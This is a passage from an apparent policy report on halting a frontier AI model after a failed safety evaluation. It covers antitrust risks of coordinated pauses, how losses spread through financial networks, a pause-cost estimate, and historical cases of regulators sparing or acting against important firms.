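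A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

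The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead considered a scheme in which one lab's failed evaluation leads other labs to pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, the risk is small because the labs have no agreement. A signed agreement to pause is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the labs had made an agreement.

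Investors who encouraged several labs to hold back could also attract antitrust attention. Tecu notes that the US Justice Department investigated airline earnings calls in which investors had pushed for "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding flights and seats.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs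 don't object to a lab slowing down on its own.

Congress could create an exemption, but Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse and proposed another way to organize safety talks. A March article in Lawfare suggested a narrower protection for safety research, modelled on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

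None of this prevents a lab from halting its own model after a failed evaluation. Felstead thought the cleanest way to allow a joint halt would be a law requiring labs to stop development at set danger thresholds, because labs obeying the law would not be conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon.

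## How losses from a halt would spread between firms

Even if a halt sends customers to a rival, the halted lab has less money to pay its suppliers. The loss may stop with the suppliers or reach their lenders, depending on how much spare cash each firm has and who owes money to whom. Economists built models of this problem to explain banking crises, and the same models can describe AI companies, which have similar ties.

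### How much each firm can pay

How much a cloud company can pay its lenders depends on how much a lab pays it. If the lab is also waiting for money from one of those lenders, each payment depends on the others. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) showed how to work out all the payments at once.

Their model has three rules, which the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) restates for banks. A firm never pays out more than it has. Its owners keep nothing until it has paid its creditors in full. If it can't pay in full, every creditor receives the same fraction of its claim. Each firm therefore pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

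pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the total firm i pays, p̄ᵢ is the total it owes, and eᵢ is its income from outside the group, such as sales to customers. The last term is the sum of what firm i receives from the other firms, where πⱼᵢ is the fraction of firm j's debts owed to firm i.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of payments satisfying this rule always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The procedure for finding it starts by assuming that every firm pays in full and identifying the firms that still can't cover their debts. It then reduces those firms' payments, checks whether any others now fall short, and repeats until no new firm does. The rounds separate the firms that fail because of the original shock from those that fail only because another firm didn't pay in full.

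### A lab, a cloud company and its creditors

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab earns 80 a year and owes a cloud company 60. The cloud company has 5 of its own and owes 30 to a chipmaker and 20 to bondholders. In a normal year, both companies pay their debts in full, leaving 20 for the lab's owners and 15 for the cloud company's owners.

Now a halt removes half of the lab's income for a year:

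1. The lab has 40 and owes 60, so it pays the cloud company 40.
2. The cloud company has that 40 and its own 5. It owes 50, so it pays out all 45.
3. Its creditors each receive 90 percent of their claims, which is 27 for the chipmaker and 18 for the bondholders.

| | Normal year | Year of the halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's owners | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cloud company's owners | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Chipmaker | 30 | 27 | 3 |
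| Bondholders | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 85 | 45 | 40 |

The two firms' owners bear 35 of the 40 in losses, although both firms default. How far the loss spreads depends on how long the halt lasts. The lab loses about 3.3 a month, so its owners' profit of 20 covers the first six months, and the lab can pay all its bills if the halt is shorter than that. The cloud company's owners absorb the loss for the next four and a half months. The chipmaker and the bondholders lose money only if the halt lasts longer than ten and a half months.

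These dates assume that the firms settle accounts once, at the end of the year. If the lab had to pay the cloud company 5 every month, it would fall short in the first month of the halt, when it would earn only about 3.3. Even a brief halt would then cause a default unless the lab had savings or could borrow. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it is in a much stronger position than this lab, which has none.

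### Reserves, guarantees and the cost of default

A richer cloud company could absorb its loss without passing any of it on to its creditors. If it had 30 of its own instead of 5, it would have 70 after the lab's reduced payment and could pay its creditors the full 50. Its owners would keep 20 instead of the usual 40. The total loss would still be 40, but the owners of the two firms would split it equally. The same halt could therefore bankrupt a neocloud but leave a hyperscaler with only a year of poor results.

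A guarantee changes who bears the loss. In the example of the cloud company with 5 of its own, if the chipmaker had promised to cover any shortfall for the bondholders, they would receive their full 20 and the chipmaker would lose 5 instead of 3. This helps if the chipmaker can afford the loss more easily than the bondholders can. But a chipmaker that has made the same promise for many customers could have to pay on all of them at once, in the same year that its chip sales fall.

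In Eisenberg and Noe's model, ties between firms determine who bears a loss but never make it larger. Real defaults destroy value, because lawyers have to be paid, staff leave and customers cancel. Rogers and Veraart added these costs to the model in 2013, an extension that *Computation of systemic risk measures* (2019) calls important. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) cites an estimate that default costs a firm an average of 21.7 percent of the market value of its assets, with wide variation.

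Suppose each default in the example wastes a fifth of what the firm has left. The lab pays only 32, so the cloud company has 37 and pays 29.6. The creditors lose 20.4 instead of 5, and the total loss rises from 40 to 55.4. This calculation is crude because it applies an estimate for assets to a single year's cash, but it shows why preventing a default can be worth far more than the unpaid bill. It also strengthens the case for emergency loans, which could prevent the 15.4 of waste.

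### Why losses on shares differ from unpaid debts

Shareholders are not promised any particular sum, so their losses don't by themselves cause a default. A creditor, however, may be counting on the money it is owed to pay its own bills. If the chipmaker in the example also owned a tenth of the lab, it would bear 2 of the 20 that the lab's owners lose, and this loss would grow steadily from the first day of the halt. Its loss on unpaid bills would start only after ten and a half months, but could then leave it unable to pay its own creditors.

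Losses on shares become more dangerous when they push a firm's value below what it needs to keep operating. Elliott and colleagues (2014) modelled this with firms that own parts of one another. Each firm also owns projects that earn money, and it suffers an extra cost if its value drops below a threshold. For example, an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes and then loses bookings, as happened to Spanair in 2012. A lab could face a similar jump in costs if its cloud company cut off its computing capacity.

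The value of each firm to investors outside the group is:

v = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹(Dp − b(v))

The matrix C gives the fraction of each firm that other firms own, and Ĉ gives the fraction left for outside investors. D shows which firm owns which projects, p gives the projects' values, and b(v) subtracts the extra costs of any firm that has failed. The inverse matrix (I − C)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, accounts for ownership through every chain of firms, including chains that lead back to the firm where they began.

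In the paper's simplest example, two firms each have one project and own half of each other. Outside investors own the other half of firm 1. They also receive some of the value of its project indirectly, because firm 1 owns half of firm 2, which owns half of firm 1. After adding up all the rounds of cross-ownership, firm 1's outside investors have a claim on two-thirds of firm 1's project and one-third of firm 2's. Each firm fails if its value drops below 50, and failure costs it 50.

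Suppose firm 1's project is worth 60 and firm 2's is worth 45. The firms are then worth 55 and 50, and both survive. If firm 2's project loses 3 in value, firm 2 is worth 48 and fails. Firm 1 loses 1 of that 3 through the shared ownership, which lowers its value to 54. It also bears a third of firm 2's failure cost, or 16.7, which lowers its value to 37.3, so it fails too. Without the failure cost, firm 1 would have lost only 1 and survived.

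Stakes in the AI industry are usually much smaller than half. Nvidia, for instance, owns 9.3 percent of the neocloud Nebius, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). In most cases, a rich supplier also owns part of a customer that owns little or none of the supplier. If a lab's failure cost 50, a company that owned a tenth of the lab would bear 5 of that. A large chipmaker could probably absorb such a loss, but a highly indebted investor might not.

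Cross-holdings can also make losses look larger than they are. If each project in the example were worth 60, each firm's shares would be worth 120, because each firm's value includes half of the other's. The shares would total 240, although the projects together were worth only 120. Adding up the falls in share value across firms that own shares in one another therefore counts some losses more than once.

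Elliott and colleagues also found that more cross-ownership doesn't always increase the danger. A firm with larger stakes in others depends less on its own projects, so it may be less likely to fail first, but it loses more when another firm fails. Spreading the same total investment over more firms connects firms that were previously separate, but eventually each stake becomes too small for one failure to matter much. Their model was most fragile between these extremes, when there were enough ties to spread losses widely and stakes were still large enough to cause further failures.

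They also simulated a group of large core firms surrounded by many small ones. When the core firms had few ties to one another, the failure of a small firm brought down only one core firm. With a moderate level of ties, failures spread widely, and with a high level, the core could resist them. The AI industry has a similar structure, with neoclouds and start-ups around a few very large companies, but the model doesn't show which level of ties the industry has reached.

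### When ties absorb losses and when they spread them

The pattern of debts matters as well as their size. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions whose banks keep deposits with one another. When customers in one region withdraw more money than usual, its banks can draw on their deposits elsewhere. This works as insurance as long as the banks together have enough cash.

If the banks don't have enough cash in total, each tries to withdraw its deposits from the others. These withdrawals cancel out and create no new cash. Banks in the region with the unexpected demand must then sell long-term investments at a loss, and they fail. AI companies would face the same problem if they all tried to collect early from one another. A lab might ask for a refund of its prepayment while its cloud company demanded earlier payment, but neither request would add to the cash they had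 between them.

Whether the failure spreads depends on a comparison between a neighbour's loss and its buffer, the amount it can raise by selling long-term investments without causing its own depositors to run. A neighbour fails if:

z(c₁ − q) > b

Here z is the deposit a region holds in the failed region, c₁ is the promised value of each unit, q is what the region recovers per unit, and b is its buffer. In Allen and Gale's chain of four regions, each region keeps deposits with only one other. If the first neighbour fails, it has to sell its investments at a loss, so the next region faces a larger shock, and eventually all four fail.

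If every region instead spreads its deposits over the other three, it needs only half as much in each. When one region fails, each neighbour then loses roughly half as much, which may be less than its buffer, so the crisis can end there. Allen and Gale also considered two separate pairs of regions, where a failure might bring down the other region in its pair but couldn't spread to the other pair. Both the most connected system and the least connected one could therefore contain a failure better than the chain.

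Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the advantage of dense ties disappears when the shock is large enough. In their model n banks owe one another money. Each normally earns a and has to pay v to outside creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks. Each bank therefore has a − v to spare. If one bank loses ε, the system changes its behaviour at this threshold:

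ε* = n(a − v)

The threshold is the banks' total spare cash. If the loss is smaller than that, a system in which every bank owes every other bank is the safest, because each creditor bears a small part of the loss. If the loss is larger, the same ties spread it to every bank, and all of them fail. Both results assume that the banks' debts to one another are large, since small debts couldn't spread much loss under any arrangement.

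Ten identical banks, each with 3 to spare, illustrate the change. Their threshold is 30. Suppose first that one bank loses 20. It uses its 3 and leaves 17 unpaid. If the other nine share this equally, each loses about 1.9 and survives. If instead the banks form a ring in which each owes money only to the next, the second bank takes the whole 17, uses its 3 and passes on 14. The loss shrinks by 3 at each step, and six banks fail before the seventh absorbs the rest.

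| Pattern of debts | Banks that fail after a loss of 20 | Banks that fail after a loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 6 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, densely tied inside | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 40, the fully connected banks would each have to absorb about 4.1, more than they can spare. Fewer banks fail when they are in separate groups, because the depositors or other outside creditors of the bank that was hit take more of the loss. Those creditors lose 25 when the banks are in separate groups and 10 when all ten are connected.

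Acemoglu and colleagues found that when p banks each suffer a loss, the threshold for each loss falls to n(a − v)/p. If this applied to AI, four labs that had to halt models with the same fault could each lose only a quarter as much as a single halted lab before the group ran out of spare cash. A halt of one model is therefore much more likely to count as a small shock than a rule that stops every lab. The researchers also found that increasing all the banks' debts to one another by the same factor made the system more fragile, whatever the pattern of those debts. Rapid growth in AI companies' commitments could have a similar effect if their spare cash didn't grow too.

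In the model's main results, all the banks are the same size, and each owes as much as it is owed. In the AI industry, by contrast, labs owe cloud companies far more than cloud companies owe them, and a hyperscaler may have more spare cash than all the neoclouds together. But if a neocloud owed money to private lenders and none to Microsoft, Microsoft's cash would not reduce those lenders' losses unless Microsoft chose to help.

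Regulators can also use the model to find the firms whose failure would do the most damage. A bank's distance from a troubled bank is the average number of steps needed to reach it, where each step moves from a bank to one of the banks that owe it money, and larger debts are followed more often. After a large shock, the banks within a certain distance of the troubled bank fail. The failure of the bank closest to all the others would therefore do the most damage, and that bank is not necessarily the one with the most partners. Similarly, an AI company in the middle of many payment chains could matter more than its size suggests.

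### Share prices and expectations

Losses can also spread through expectations to firms that have no financial ties to the halted lab. Allen and Gale left this channel out of their model but noted that a shock in one region may lead people to expect another elsewhere, and that this expectation can then cause the crisis. Investors might similarly take one failed evaluation as a sign that other labs' models have the same fault, or that governments have become more willing to order halts.

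Such beliefs can cost shareholders more than the halt. Suppose the lab in the earlier example normally earns its owners 20 a year, and investors value it at 20 times that amount, or 400. A year without profit costs the owners 20, or 5 percent of the lab's value. If investors now expect a similar halt every fourth year, they expect an average profit of 15 and value the lab at 300. Its shares lose a quarter of their value before a second halt happens. But if investors think the fault is specific to one lab, shares in its rivals could rise.

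The two-firm example from Elliott and colleagues shows how expectations can directly cause failures. Suppose both projects are worth 60, so each firm is worth 60 and can survive. If everyone expects firm 2 to fail, firm 1's share of the failure cost reduces its value to 43.3, which is below its threshold. Firm 1 then fails, which pushes firm 2 below its threshold too. With the same projects and ownership, both firms can survive or both can fail, depending on what people expect.

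A fall in share prices can also force investors to sell if they bought with borrowed money. For example, a hedge fund might buy shares worth 100 with 20 of its own money and 80 borrowed from a lender. The lender might require the fund's own money to cover at least a fifth of the shares' value. If prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth 90 and only 10 of that is the fund's own money. The fund then has to sell shares worth 40 to meet the requirement, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England found in July 2026 that leverage, or investing with borrowed money, had increased significantly in equity markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

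Falling share prices can then leave firms unable to pay their debts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that AI firms had closer links with credit markets and one another, so a drop in share prices could lead to losses on lending. A company whose shares have fallen finds it harder to raise money by selling new shares, and its lenders may demand more interest or refuse to renew its loans. Glasserman and Young, in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, distinguish this kind of funding run from a cascade of defaults. They cite the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers as an example of a run, and describe the rescue of the insurer AIG as an attempt to prevent a cascade.

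A lab that depends on new investment could suffer from a funding run long before its suppliers missed any payments. Regulators who looked only at debts between firms would miss this danger.

### An estimate for a general pause

In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey estimated that a worldwide pause in AI development would, in his central case, immediately lower the S&P 500 by about 28 percent. He imagined an international agency limiting the largest data centres for two years from the start of 2028, with a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Progress would slow to a fifth of its usual speed. Companies would at first spend 90 percent less on training, although cheaper computing capacity would encourage people to use existing models more.

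McCluskey wrote a computer model that compares the industry's revenue up to 2040 with and without the pause. In the model, the pause would cut the 2028 revenue of the fast-growing part of the industry from $1.52 trillion to $911 billion. He assumed that investors would then adjust the price they pay for each dollar of profit to reflect slower growth and lower interest rates. He expected interest rates in 2029 of roughly 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without any AI regulation, and the lower rates would soften the fall in share prices. He also assumed that share prices would briefly fall too far, as investors became more cautious and some had to repay loans secured by shares.

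| Group of companies | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −28% | −18% |

The immediate fall ranged from 19 to 36 percent under different assumptions about how much economic growth depends on AI and how much of AI's near-term value depends on training new models. The length of the pause made little difference. A one-year pause produced a fall of 27.5 percent and a four-year pause 29.6 percent. In this model, then, sales lost during the pause account for less than half of the fall. Investors also expect slower progress after the pause ends.

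McCluskey acknowledged that some of his assumptions were fairly arbitrary. For example, he assumed that investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040 if nobody paused AI. Investors who expected less growth would lose less. The model also implies a loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the assumed value of all the companies in the table. The percentage losses he estimates therefore can't follow directly from the lost revenue, and they depend heavily on how he scaled it down. They are better read as one investor's judgement of the rough size of the shock than as a forecast.

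Halting one model would cause much smaller losses than a general pause, because other labs could keep training and selling. During a general pause, chipmakers would lose orders from every lab at once, and investors would revise their expectations for many years ahead. A single halt would have that effect on investors only if they thought it was the first of many.

Even the large falls McCluskey describes would be losses on shares, and most would not directly cause defaults. The five hyperscalers he considers would still be worth about $14.5 trillion after the initial fall, more than three times the debts and other commitments that the Federal Reserve counted in November for those companies and two others. Smaller firms with heavy debts and few customers would be in more danger. McCluskey expected only "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and he expected voters worried about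 their jobs to support one.

### Data needed to model the real network

To apply these models to a real halt, regulators would need to know what each firm owes every other firm, not just its total debt. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017) found that errors in how debts are divided between creditors could greatly change the payments, even when the same banks defaulted. Rough estimates might therefore identify the firms in danger but not the creditors who would lose most.

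| Data | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the halted model, and how much of it would move to other models | The size of the first loss and who gains from it |
| Each firm's cash, unused credit and unavoidable costs | How long it could keep paying |
| Amounts and due dates of debts between each pair of firms | Where missed payments would go, and when |
| Order in which creditors are paid, and the collateral they hold | How a shortfall would be divided |
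| Guarantees and the events that trigger them | Which losses would move to another firm |
| Shareholdings, and loans secured by those shares | Whether falling prices would force sales |
| Cost of a default or of losing access to computing capacity | How much the original loss would grow |

Public records cover only part of this list. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* sorts ties by type and direction and records the evidence for each one, but that evidence is not always detailed enough to calculate a loss. Its entry for OpenAI and Nvidia, for example, describes a 2025 letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A clearing model would need the signed contracts, including their cancellation terms.

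*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) uses a clearing model on a synthetic network to study how a security breach at an AI vendor could spread through banks. Researchers can use such a network to find which features make contagion worse, but an official couldn't use it to predict whether halting a particular model would bankrupt a particular neocloud.

Private lending is one of the hardest financial ties to trace, because many private lenders publish little about individual loans. The Bank of England's *Opening remarks July 2026* (2026) described private credit as complex and opaque, but reported that a system-wide exercise with asset managers was reducing the gaps in its data. Labs, cloud companies and their lenders could take part in a similar exercise for AI, reporting what they would do if a major model went offline for one, six or twelve months. Their answers would also reveal plans not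 recorded in contracts, such as whether a supplier would give a halted lab more time to pay.

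## When regulators spared important firms, and when they did not

Financial ties can keep a failed model on sale only if officials yield to the pressure those ties create. Officials have faced comparable pressure over savings institutions, banks and an aircraft maker. They sometimes let firms break a rule for years, and sometimes acted despite heavy losses. None of these cases involved AI, but they show which conditions made officials more lenient.

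### US savings and loan associations, 1980–1989

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to home buyers at rates fixed for decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with combined assets of $220 billion were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits.

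These thrifts were supposed to hold capital, a cushion of their own money, equal to 5 percent of their insured deposits. Their supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, closed some of those that fell short but let most stay open. It cut the requirement to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982, and it relaxed the accounting rules so that more thrifts appeared to comply.

One of the new rules let thrifts record losses as assets. Suppose a failing thrift owed depositors $100,000 and held a $100,000 mortgage that was worth only $80,000 because its interest rate was low. A healthy thrift that took over both could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's reported capital.

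The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), the government fund that insured thrift deposits, had $6.3 billion in reserves at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost the fund about four times that much.

Closing the thrifts would have required public money. A cabinet council chaired by Treasury Secretary Donald Regan opposed spending it, and the administration did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts at once. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Thomson (1993) noted in *The Cost of Buying Time* that even a determined regulator could not have closed many thrifts, because the president would not ask for the money and Congress would not provide it.

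The economist Edward Kane added a less flattering explanation, which is that regulators are supposed to protect taxpayers but also answer to politicians and care about their own careers. An official who admits a large loss takes the blame for it, while one who waits may have left before anyone finds out. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, argued that the accounting rules protected senior officials' reputations. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, blamed Congress and the insurer jointly, and called the insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies".

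The delay gave these thrifts a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has assets of 90 and owes insured depositors 100. If it closes now, the insurer loses 10 and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, it can make a bet with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30. After a win, the owners have 10. After a loss, they still have nothing, but the insurer has to cover 40. The bet loses 5 on average and doubles the insurer's expected loss to 20, but the owners want to make it because they have nothing left to lose.

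Thrifts' total assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, and many of them moved from home loans into risky property development. From 1984 the Bank Board tried to tighten its rules, but the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress opposed it. In Texas, where many institutions were in trouble, even healthy thrifts had to pay savers half a percentage point more interest in 1987 than thrifts elsewhere did.

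Forbearance lasted for most of the decade, until Congress paid for a clean-up in August 1989. The FDIC put the eventual cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, while the commission estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion. The difference probably overstates the cost of waiting, because the later figure includes thrifts that were solvent or did not yet exist in 1983. The $25 billion may also be too low. Kane estimated that losses had reached $100 billion by 1982, and a former chairman of the Bank Board supported that figure in testimony to Congress.

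Other studies tried to isolate the effect of delay. Thomson cites an estimate of $66 billion, in 1990 dollars, for 1,130 thrifts, but Kane and Yu pointed out that this estimate covers only thrifts that failed and leaves out those that used the extra time to recover. Another study avoided this problem by following 952 thrifts that missed their capital standard at the end of 1979. By July 1992, regulators had closed 362 of them, at more than twice the projected cost of resolving all 952 in 1980.

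The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill disagreed. They found that many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks, and concluded that waiting between 1985 and 1989 had saved taxpayers money. Kane and Yu used the same financial reports but estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and counted the return the government should have earned for carrying the owners' risk. By this measure, forbearance lost money overall, but delaying a closure by a year or less produced a gain about as often as a loss, not counting some indirect costs. A short delay with a fixed end may therefore be defensible, but the thrift regulators kept extending theirs.

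### Japanese banks in the 1990s

Japan's regulators were lenient for about as long. Share prices fell roughly 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their banks. International rules required banks that operated abroad to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank that admitted a loan had gone bad had to set aside money to cover it, which reduced its capital.

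The banks had a way to avoid this. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explain that a bank usually had to set aside 70 percent of the value of a loan classed as "at risk", but at most 15 percent if it restructured the loan. Banks could also lend a troubled company enough to pay the interest on its old loans, a practice called evergreening.

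Officials publicly denied that there was a serious problem. In 1997 the Ministry of Finance insisted that the banks would need no public money. A vice minister said in February 1999 that their difficulties would be over within weeks, and in 2002 the financial regulator still described them as well capitalized.

Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, tested whether banks were favouring their weakest customers. They matched companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange with each of their lenders from 1993 to 1999, and estimated the probability that a lender would increase its loans to a company in a given year. Lenders were more likely to increase loans to companies with lower profits and fewer liquid assets. This tendency was stronger at banks whose capital was close to the legal minimum. It was not statistically significant at lenders that were neither banks nor part of the borrower's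 corporate group.

Peek and Rosengren argued that banks could not have done this so aggressively without the government's complicity. Their evidence was consistent with a government that wanted to avoid costly bank bailouts and more company closures. Voters were tired of paying for rescues, and the budget deficit was growing.

Corporate ties made the problem worse, because a company's main bank was more likely than other lenders to increase its loans when the company was weak. In the AI industry, similar ties could make a halt easier. A cloud company that owned shares in a halted lab might give it more time to pay its bills, and officials would then have less reason to spare the model to save the lab.

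Caballero and colleagues measured how far the practice had spread by comparing the interest each company paid with the lowest rate the safest borrowers could expect. By the early 2000s, about 30 percent of the listed companies they studied appeared to receive subsidized credit. These companies kept workers and customers that would otherwise have gone to more productive firms. The increase in such companies during the 1990s reduced healthy firms' investment by 4 to 36 percent a year, depending on the industry.

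Sparing a failed model could harm careful labs in much the same way. A lab that delayed its release to add safeguards would lose customers to a competitor that did not.

### Elections and weak banking systems

The thrift and Japanese cases both involved many weak firms, but two cases can't show that the number of weak firms caused the leniency. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç tested for this effect among the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks in their sample, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32.

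*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) found that governments in emerging markets were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2013) found that US banks were also about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor, and that a lack of political competition explained all of this reduction. The dates of these elections don't depend on the condition of the banks, so the delays are hard to explain by anything except politics.

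Their later study asked whether a government treats a failing bank more gently when other banks are weak too. A simple count of closures could mislead, because a weak bank may disappear through a merger before the government acts. Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, therefore modelled both ways of leaving the sample at once:

λⱼ(t | X) = bⱼ(t) × exp(βⱼX + μⱼ)

Here λⱼ is the rate at which banks that have survived until time t exit in way j, either through government takeover or closure, or through acquisition by another bank. bⱼ(t) is the underlying rate at that time. X contains measures of the bank, the economy and the health of the country's other banks, and βⱼ measures how strongly each is related to the exit rate. μⱼ accounts for unobserved differences between banks.

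Whether a government took over or closed a bank depended partly on the health of other banks. The rate of takeover or closure was 15 to 40 percent higher when other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. Brown and Dinç called this pattern "too many to fail". It held after they accounted for economic growth, financial crises and bank size, and it was stronger for larger banks.

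The study also tested why governments held back. The AI argument depends on officials fearing that losses will spread from one firm to another. Brown and Dinç found no evidence that banks received more leniency because they had borrowed heavily from other banks. This test was fairly weak, since the data were yearly and such loans often last only a night. They also found no sign that governments were worried about revealing bad news about other banks.

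However, the effect was stronger in countries with larger budget deficits, which suggests that governments were postponing the cost of a clean-up. The study is therefore good evidence that officials hold back when many firms are in trouble, but not that they do so because of financial ties between those firms.

The results cover only takeovers and closures. Governments may also have restricted or supported weak banks in ways that left no reliable record. In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took the bank over and kept it running instead of shutting it down.

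Regulators are sometimes right to delay. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that closing weak banks too readily could cause a collapse that waiting would have avoided, but argues that regulators should have less freedom to be lenient where information is poor and officials' interests differ more from the public's. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list several such private interests, including the wish to hide weak supervision or past mistakes.

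AI supervisors have poor information too, since labs know far more about their models than officials do. An official who had publicly approved a model's release would have a personal reason to doubt the result if the model later failed a test.

### HSBC, 2012

Officials can also punish a firm leniently while insisting that it correct its behaviour. In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had broken US sanctions laws and failed to maintain effective controls against money laundering. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had moved at least $881 million through the bank's US business. The Justice Department filed charges but agreed to postpone prosecution for five years. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and accepted an outside monitor, and a court dismissed the charges in 2017 at the department's request.

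*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury records to examine the Justice Department's decision not to prosecute HSBC. According to the report, the department's money-laundering specialists recommended prosecution, but its leaders, including Attorney General Eric Holder, decided against it because they feared the effect on the financial system. British officials had raised the same concern with their US counterparts. A conviction for money laundering could have led a US regulator to revoke the bank's licence.

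Republican staff were criticizing a Democratic administration, so the report is not a neutral source. But Holder himself had told senators in March 2013 that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute, although he later denied that any bank was too big to charge.

Of these episodes, the HSBC case is the clearest evidence that fear of wider losses changed a decision about one firm. Prosecutors dropped a punishment that might have closed the bank and imposed a fine and supervision instead, but they did not let the misconduct continue. For AI, the equivalent would be to withdraw the dangerous model but spare the lab a ruinous fine. It would be far more worrying if officials accepted a fine and left the model on sale.

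### Lehman Brothers, 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers was important enough to expect a rescue, but it filed for bankruptcy without one on 15 September 2008, with $639 billion of assets. Six months earlier, US officials had helped another bank buy Bear Stearns, a smaller rival of Lehman. They hoped Barclays would buy Lehman, but the British regulator would not waive a rule requiring Barclays to get its shareholders' approval first.

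Officials refused to rescue Lehman Brothers, but no regulator was enforcing a safety rule. The reasons for the refusal are disputed. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, first told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He later said that the Fed could not legally lend to Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman did have enough collateral and that officials were worried about the political reaction to another rescue.

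Officials remained tough for about a day before the Fed agreed, on 16 September, to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds later that week, and in October Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. Brown and Dinç saw this sequence as consistent with their theory, because officials dealt quickly with Bear Stearns while its problems seemed isolated and turned to broad support once many banks were weak.

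Lehman's failure shows that officials don't always rescue important firms, especially when rescues are unpopular. It also shows why they might fear acting against such a firm without a plan for its creditors. But Lehman's creditors lost access to their money because the whole firm failed, and withdrawing one model wouldn't necessarily make an AI firm fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2020

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison, because regulators halted a product and its maker survived. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

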